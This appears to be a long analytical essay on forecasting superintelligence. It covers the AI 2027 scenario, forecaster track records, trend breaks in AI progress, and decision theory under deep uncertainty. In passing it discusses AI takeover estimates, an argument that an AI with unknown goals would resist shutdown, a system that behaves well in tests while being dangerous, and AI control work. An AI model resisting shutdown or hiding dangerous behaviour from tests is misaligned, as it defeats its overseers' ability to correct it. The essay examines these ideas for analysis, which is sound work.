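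The AI 2027 team wrote its scenario one period at a time, asking what would follow from the period before. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They extended existing trends, asked experts for comments and ran wargames, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI took part in a role-playing exercise that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, organized at a conference in Berkeley.

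AI 2027 presents its scenario as one of many possible futures. It compares forecasting the effects of superhuman AI to predicting how a third world war would go, but says superhuman AI would be an even bigger departure from the past. It describes its forecast through the end of 2026 as much better founded than the rest.

AI 2027 added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its median dates were somewhat later. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 45% spread over many later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total chance first passes 50%. Many readers took the title for a firm prediction of the date.

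A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has 20 independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this kind of multiplication explicitly, but a reader absorbed in a good story can easily forget to do it. The advantage of a scenario is that its writers have to make the parts fit together, and other people can check many of the details as the dates pass.

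The scenario relies mostly on trends up to the arrival of superintelligence, and partly on constraints after that. For example, its estimate of how fast a superintelligence could build robots draws on how quickly American factories switched to making aircraft in the Second World War. The scenario treats the effects of a much smarter mind as at least partly predictable, although the mind's methods had to be guessed.

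### Easy predictions and hard ones

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares separate easy predictions from hard ones. You can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though you can't predict where any one molecule will go. Similarly, they think it is easy to predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, but hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive or how it would defeat humans. The book includes a story about how this could happen, which they offer as an illustration and not as a forecast.

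Yudkowsky and Soares use something close to the animal comparison to explain why nobody can foresee how a superintelligence would defeat humans, since the weaker side in a conflict may not know what is possible. They rely on Vingean uncertainty to predict who would win. Neither argument shows that a superintelligence would want anything that kills people. They support that claim by arguing that training produces goals nobody intended, and that an agent with almost any such goal would use up the matter and energy that humans need.

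It is easy to predict that ice will melt in hot water, because almost all the arrangements its molecules could end up in are liquid. The prediction about superintelligence is easy in the same way only if almost all the goals that training might produce would be fatal. As Tarsney pointed out, the existing theorems about power give only limited support to claims like this, and developers do not choose goals at random. Anthropic's experiments also produced better behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that success with weaker systems would carry over to one that could overpower its makers, and nobody can safely test whether it would. The end point is easy to predict for someone who accepts their account of training, which most of their critics reject.

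### Asking panels of forecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, held a tournament in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions about world events, gave a median of 0.38%. The participants debated each other for months but hardly changed their minds.

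Since 2025 the institute has also put regular questions about AI to a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It has asked about economic effects, such as the share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, and about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The median expert expected an impact similar to electricity's, which is a forecast of how large the impact will be but not of what AI will do.

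This method doesn't assume any particular view of superintelligence. One participant may reason from physics, another from animals and a third from the history of economic growth, and the institute reports the spread of their answers. The questions must be ones that somebody can settle later, so most of them are about things that people already measure. Forecasters in 1900 could have answered a question about the number of cars in 1950, but nobody would have thought to ask them about antibiotic resistance.

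### Eighteen months of underestimates

Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the institute's panel in August 2025, has compared its forecasts and several others with what happened. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Reading the leaders' "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have produced fairly accurate forecasts.

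| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
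| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical error was larger than the table shows. His forecast of six hours for the length of software tasks was more accurate. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may turn out to be too high.

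Forecasts were least accurate in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the progress in mathematics, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

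Todd blames two mistakes for most of his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also expected test scores to rise by the same number of points in each period, rather than by the same multiple. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in a few months will reach 32% after three more periods of the same length if it keeps doubling, but only 10% if it keeps gaining two points. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

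All the misses in the table may have much the same cause. A model that reasons better scores higher in both mathematics and programming, and more people pay to use it. If ten forecasts were too low because AI in general advanced quickly, they are closer to one error than to ten. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, although he included his own bad ones.

Forecasts of wider economic effects were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on total output or employment by now. But many of them had also expected much weaker AI. If they had known in 2025 how capable the models of 2026 would be, they might well have predicted larger economic effects and been wrong. They may have underestimated how fast AI would improve and overestimated how much a given improvement would change the economy, so that the two errors cancelled out.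 Forecasting the effects of superintelligence depends more on judging how much a given improvement will change, and the record hardly tests that judgment.

### The forecasts that came too early

The most famous predictions, taken alone, suggest that forecasters are usually too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of them and had settled five by August 2026. Four of those five had failed, all because they expected too much too soon. In 2016, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

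The one successful forecast was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think achieved in 2025 with 35 points out of 42. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance on average, and AI experts 8.6%. Five forecasts are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, and the site features the most prominent ones, which tend to be bold. Still, they suggest that believing every confident executive would be a mistake, as was the panels' expectation of slow progress.

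The AI 2027 scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its numbers for 2025 with the results and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%, and Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best model scored 74.5%, up from 72% when the scenario came out. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company.

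The scenario was published in April 2025, and its period of rapid change begins 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of that period to December 2027 and its end from the close of 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo give about the same dates. They thought somewhat later dates were more likely, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, but nine months later they had changed their minds.

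### Trends that change direction

Most AI forecasts extend a line on a graph, so they fail when its slope changes. One widely used graph, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, shows the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the doubling time for recent models was about three and a half months. If AI can do one-hour tasks today, in two years it would do 11-hour tasks on the old trend and 116-hour tasks on the new one.

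METR mentioned a possible speed-up in its original report but had only six data points for it. Later work suggests the speed-up is real. Epoch AI (2026), in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, fitted several curves to past results and tested how well each predicted results held back from the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the task lengths could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

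An even sharper change appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published figures on its models' pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about what comes next. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower loss means better prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

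The size of the change depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts it at four to ten times. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI admits that its code sample is small.

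A forecaster still has to decide how to extend the new line. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that much of the jump was OpenAI catching up. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years' worth of research all at once. If so, the line should flatten again once the backlog is used up, and extending it through 2027 would overestimate progress. A forecaster who believes AI is now speeding up its own development would instead expect the line to get steeper.

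There are similar doubts about why Anthropic's models began to improve faster. In a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company has sped up a second time. The writer suspects that Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning models a year later than OpenAI. Many people instead credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research, but agents were not good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's.

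Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Techkoll reports that the Epoch index and a similar one from METR kept the same slope when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's products improved enormously in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its pretraining hardly improved. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the later stage in which developers reward the model for good answers. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A researcher in 2022 could have guessed the loss of a 2026 model almost exactly without knowing that the model would solve famous mathematical problems.

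Measures of ability can also mislead, because test problems are tidier than real jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their employees give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If task length doubles every three and a half months, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress. That delay would be modest if the gap between tests and real work stayed constant, but Naam finds that it is growing.

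### One group's changing dates

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project publish a new forecast every few months, so readers can see how they respond to evidence. They forecast, among other things, when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for this was 2029, later than in the scenario. By April he had moved it to mid-2028, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) presents this change as proof that the group revises its dates in both directions. In August the dates moved only slightly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they had better evidence and felt somewhat more confident.

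Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Four-fifths of a doubling is 2^0.8, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. But METR also said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times,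 which by the same calculation would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 times.

The group then tried several ways of predicting the date. Most gave 2027, and one gave mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods start from the same report or from Anthropic's own figures. One method takes the group's old model and keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. If a model gave 4% to something that then happened, the event may have been chance, or the model may be wrong. If the model is wrong, its unlikely futures are not a reliable guide either. The group looked for the fault in its model but could not reach a firm conclusion.

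Other forecasters reacted to the same report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected further revisions, including one by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback. Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Unlike most forecasts on record, this one concerns the effects of very capable AI on the world, and people will soon know whether the takeover happened. But Christiano describes only a possibility, so a year without a takeover would not prove him wrong.

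### Moving a forecast or widening it

Forecasters have reason to expect faster AI progress than they would otherwise have predicted, and to give a wider range around it, because past forecasts have tended to be too low but the errors have varied widely. Revenue reached the superforecasters' figure about half a year early, while the score on FrontierMath was nearly three times Todd's forecast with months to spare. In another survey, people expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 to be 88%, and it was 81%. Raising every forecast by the same proportion would not have corrected these errors. An increase of half, for example, would have left the FrontierMath forecast far too low and put the SWE-bench forecast above 100%.

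Forecasters who correct for a past bias also need some reason to think it will last. For decades, they usually expected AI to progress faster than it did. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. A forecaster who had learned from these failures would have been too cautious in 2021. That year, professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a test of competition math problems, to reach about 13% by mid-2022, and it reached 50%. Todd's approach of looking for the mistake behind a bad forecast is safer than adding a fixed amount to the next one, because forecasters may no longer be making that mistake.

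Forecasters who expect next year's news to move their predicted date earlier should move it now. Those who repeatedly revise their dates in the same direction have probably been reacting too slowly. The AI Futures Project does better than most by this standard, since its dates moved later and then earlier. But they moved by a year or two within eighteen months, so no one should rely much on the latest one.

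These results concern test scores, revenue and the use of AI at work before superintelligence exists, so none of them tests a forecast about superintelligence itself. Vinge's range of dates has not yet passed, and even if it proves right, that won't be evidence for or against his claim that the aftermath is unknowable.

The chance that superintelligence kills everyone by 2100 is the chance that it arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. One forecaster could reach the superforecasters' extinction figure of 0.38% from a 38% chance of arrival and a 1% chance of disaster, and another from 3.8% and 10%. If rapid progress then made arrival almost certain, the first forecaster's total would rise to about 1% and the second's to about 10%. The record of recent years gives both reason to raise their estimate of arrival, but it doesn't show how likely disaster would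 be afterward. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found little connection between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about the long term.

AI may soon do much of this forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers do not yet know how well this skill will carry over to conditional questions, such as how the result of an election would change the chance of a stock market crash. They can check answers to ordinary questions against thousands of known results, but there are none for conditional questions about superintelligence, so an AI could answer these much better than a human without anyone being able to tell.

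## What should people do if the outcome cannot be forecast?

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI now, even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Some people treat this ignorance as a reason to stop developing AI, and others as a reason to continue.

Bostrom's 1998 objection to the strong claim applies to both groups. If people can know nothing useful in advance, they have no reason to try to steer the outcome in either direction.

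This limits what people who believe the strong claim can consistently recommend, though it does not refute the claim, because a true belief can have unwelcome consequences. They cannot argue for a ban on the grounds that superintelligence would be a disaster, or for a faster race on the grounds that it would cure diseases. They could say that they prefer a familiar world to an unknown one, but someone dying of cancer might prefer the unknown one.

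Sandberg complained that the strong claim ends inquiry. Vinge's 2007 talk gives this complaint some support, since in it he set aside every future with a singularity. Sandberg also worried that people who imagine the singularity as a transformation into something wholly unknowable might come to see it as destiny and feel helpless.

### Going ahead without knowing

Tyler Cowen thinks people should go ahead with AI even though they do not know what will happen. *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) argues that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. Cowen thinks the right response to predictions of an AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He also thinks arguing about catastrophe misleads people by making them more pessimistic the longer they talk, because it is easier to describe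 how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated future would fit together.

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option. He argues that Americans have lived through an unusual period without radical technological change, and that this period is ending whatever they do. He concludes that they should "take the plunge" and at least get the benefits of AI.

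His warning about stories of destruction is a good one, but people also overlook dangers that are hard to imagine. Manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, and scientists did not identify the danger to the ozone layer until 1974.

Cowen's conclusion also depends on several forecasts. He expects AI to bring immense benefits and help with other threats to humanity. He expects China to build it if America waits, and sees no prospect of an international agreement. Some of these are short-term forecasts, which he thinks people can make, though imperfectly. But he also expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, which is a judgment about the long-term effects he says nobody can predict.

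A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* pointed out that engineers can predict that a reactor design might melt down even if they don't know what nuclear power will do to society. If a superintelligence would kill people soon after being switched on, the history of printing has little bearing on the danger.

In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (May 2023), Cowen complained that worried people are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. But an uncertain risk can still justify precautions. Most people who insure their houses against fire never have a fire. Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how serious the restriction's drawbacks are.

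### Unknown and unlikely

Scott Alexander, who later helped write AI 2027, accused Cowen of arguing that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. He argues that nobody would know what it was going to do, and that this uncertainty would not be a reason to relax.

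Alexander considers whether past cases could justify Cowen's calm. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they took up farming, and none killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second count is rough, because some of those predecessors probably evolved into their successors rather than being wiped out. Still, Alexander is right that the choice of past cases determines the answer, and Cowen gave no argument for his choice.

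Alexander thought about the question at length and estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction. He recommends a probability of 50% for someone who knows nothing about a statement. This rule also fails. If someone has hidden a ball and you know nothing about its colour, the rule would have you give a 50% chance each to red, blue and green, which already adds up to 150%.

### Counting the possibilities

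The usual way to avoid that mistake is to list all the possibilities and give each an equal probability, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. The principle can give almost any answer when applied to superintelligence.

One forecaster might list two outcomes, one good and one bad, and give each a 50% chance. Another might list ten and give each 10%. If humans flourish in one of the ten, and in the other nine die out, live as pets, obey a dictator whom AI keeps in power, or suffer in some other way, the chance of a bad outcome is 90%. An optimist could just as easily list nine good outcomes and one bad one, which would make that chance 10%.

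Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent the bad outcomes but would itself do a fifth as much harm as they would. It is worth taking if the chance of a bad outcome is above 20%.

| Outcomes on the list | Chance of a bad outcome | Take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 1 bad | 50% | Yes |
| 1 good, 9 bad | 90% | Yes |
| 9 good, 1 bad | 10% | No |
| 99 good, 1 bad | 1% | No |

These forecasters know equally little about superintelligence and assign different probabilities only because they listed the outcomes differently, so their ignorance cannot justify those probabilities. It makes sense to give each face of a die an equal chance because the faces are physically alike and people have thrown dice many times. Nobody has a similar reason to treat "humans flourish" and "humans live as pets" as equally likely.

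Listing the possible outcomes in more detail does not show how likely each one is. Almost none of the possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms contains a living person, but this does not make extinction nearly certain. Almost none of them contains a city either, and cities exist because people arranged matter for a purpose. A superintelligence would also have purposes, so to estimate what it would do, a forecaster needs information about them, such as how developers trained it.

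The simplest argument that an AI with unknown goals would resist being switched off has the same weakness, because it also counts outcomes. If staying on can lead to three outcomes and being switched off leads to one, the argument puts the chance of resistance at three in four. Describing the three outcomes as a single outcome lowers that figure to one in two.

### Using a range

A forecaster whose evidence does not support a single probability can use a range instead, such as a 5% to 60% chance of a bad outcome. Formally, these "imprecise probabilities" are a set of probability assignments that each fit the evidence. Under a common decision rule, one action is better than another only if it does better under every assignment in the set.

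With a range of 5% to 60%, the precaution above is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, because it is worthwhile at 60% but not at 5%. A precaution that cost a fiftieth as much as the harm would be worthwhile throughout the range, so imprecise probabilities can still guide some decisions.

Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. If the first precaution became slightly cheaper, someone who put the risk at exactly 20% would take it, but someone whose estimate ranged from 5% to 60% would still be undecided.

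The philosopher Adam Elga objects that people with imprecise probabilities can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose you are offered two bets on an event, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both gains $5 for certain, and anyone with a single probability for the event would want at least one. But someone whose probability ranges from 10% to 80% could reasonably refuse both. Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that someone who knows both bets are coming can plan to take both.

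### Consequences that nobody has thought of

A range of probabilities still requires a list of outcomes. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues that people who want to help everyone, however distant in space or time, do not have an adequate list. DiGiovanni calls this problem unawareness. Some futures have never occurred to anyone, and people can describe others only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips and one that leaves 1% of it to humans.

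DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown consequences cancel out, because people do not discover possibilities at random. They tend to notice the ones that interest them or make their plans look good, so the consequences they have missed could be better or worse than the ones they know about. For example, people who warned about superintelligence in the early 2010s hoped to make it safer, but their warnings unexpectedly helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, which then sped up the race to build it.

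DiGiovanni's main example is work on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He estimates how much this work changes the probability of four futures and how good each future would be on an arbitrary scale.

| Who shapes the future | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
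| Benevolent humans | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of values, the total effect is

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

With the second set it is −0.0122, so the work does harm, although only the value of a future under benevolent humans has changed. In another of his examples, the values stay the same but control work raises the chance of an AI takeover, perhaps by making companies complacent, and the effect again changes from good to bad.

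DiGiovanni admits that he made up the numbers, but he claims that nobody has grounds for much narrower ranges. That claim is the most doubtful part of the argument. With the other numbers unchanged, control work does good if a future under benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42, which is about twice the value of a future under the AI. Many people would think it is obviously worth more than that, especially if they care mainly about humans. Someone who only wanted people alive today to survive would not have to compare civilizations spread across the universe, but they would still have to ask whether control work makes a takeover less likely.

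DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) concludes that concern for everyone's good does not justify preferring any action to any other. Bostrom saw a similar conclusion as a reason to doubt the strong claim, but DiGiovanni accepts the conclusion and thinks people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. A judge quoted in *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* doubted that turning to other values avoids the problem. The judge argued that any plausible morality has to give some weight to consequences, for instance by preferring to save two drowning children over one, and that nobody knows all the consequences of saving a child.

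*A case for ignoring unawareness* presents the argument that if DiGiovanni is right, no choice is better than any other, so people may as well assume he is wrong. He answers that if he is right, people should decide based on their other values, which might favour a different choice. For example, someone who had planned to mislead the public for the sake of the distant future would have a reason to stop. People who ignore unawareness also go back to relying on their earlier forecasts.

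In August 2026 a competition for criticisms of the argument attracted 76 essays. None significantly changed the judges' minds (Aldred, 2026, *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition*). This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and another had written a paper with him on the subject.

Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the all-or-nothing rule with degrees of preference. If the harm is 100, the precaution costs 20 and the risk is between 5% and 60%, the precaution's net benefit is between −15 and 40. The midpoint is 12.5, so Vinding's method would favour the precaution to some degree. One judge objected that the ends of such ranges are "hopelessly fuzzy". If the top of the risk range were 30%, not 60%, the midpoint would be −2.5 and the method would favour doing nothing.

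### Acting on what people can foresee

Another reply is to act on the consequences that people can foresee and set aside the rest. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) develop two versions of this idea in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. A mosquito net protects the child who sleeps under it, but nobody can say whether it will make people better or worse off in a thousand years. If people set aside the unclear effects, the child's safety can be reason enough to provide the net. Kollin and colleagues conclude that this approach favours helping people soon over trying to shape the distant future.

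The two versions can give different answers. Suppose a choice between options A and B affects three people, and the result depends on a coin that may be heavily biased either way. The table shows how much better or worse off each person would be under B.

| Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 |
| Bob | +10 | −5 |
| Carl | −5 | +10 |
| Total | +4 | +4 |

The "bottom-up" version leaves out Bob and Carl, because it is unclear which option is better for either of them. Only Ann remains, so it favours A. The "top-down" version uses the largest group for which the better option is clear. Here that is all three people together, so it favours B. A has the worse total however the coin lands, but *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up version on the ground that reasons to help come from individual people. Ann is the only person with a clear complaint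 against either option, and her complaint is against B.

Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Both also need forecasts, though usually short-term ones. A net that saves a two-year-old might give that child another sixty years of life. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, most of those sixty years will come after it. Counting them as a foreseeable benefit means predicting that the child will survive in a world with superintelligence and have a life worth living.

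### Keeping options open and waiting

People who cannot tell whether an irreversible step is good can put it off. Suppose that launching a superintelligence would gain 100 if it went well and lose 100 if it went badly. Waiting would cost 5 and would reveal which of the two would happen, so people could then launch it only if it was safe. If *p* is the probability that it would go well, the expected results are

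launching now: 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100

waiting: 100*p* − 5

Waiting is better than launching now if *p* is below 95%, and better than never launching if *p* is above 5%. A forecaster who knows only that *p* lies between those figures can therefore favor waiting without a more exact number.

However, the calculation depends on a forecast that people will learn the answer while they wait. If they learn nothing, they have given up 5 for no benefit. They might also learn less than they hope, since a dangerous system could behave well in every test its makers can safely run.

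The calculation also assumes that nobody else launches first, and Cowen disputes this. Suppose *p* is 50% and a rival's launch would have the same chance of going well. Waiting is still better if the chance that the rival launches first is below 90%. If the rival is more careless and its launch has only a 25% chance of going well, the limit falls to 45%. People who agree about the dangers of superintelligence could therefore disagree about waiting because they make different forecasts about China or a competing company.

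Other ways of keeping options open also rely on forecasts. Vinding recommends doing more research and building up flexible resources. But saved money is useful only if it can still buy influence once superintelligence exists. DiGiovanni points out that safety research can also make AI more capable.

Delay can also give people time to think through what they already know. Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests that people are often unaware of a consequence because they have not had time to work it out from facts they already have. In his model, they can estimate how likely they are to have missed something and keep thinking until that probability is low enough. This should work best where people already have the important facts, as they did long before the first hot-air balloon. More thinking would not have helped a planner in 1930 foresee the atomic bomb,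 which depended on a later discovery. To decide when to stop thinking and act, people who follow West's advice also need some idea of when superintelligence will arrive.
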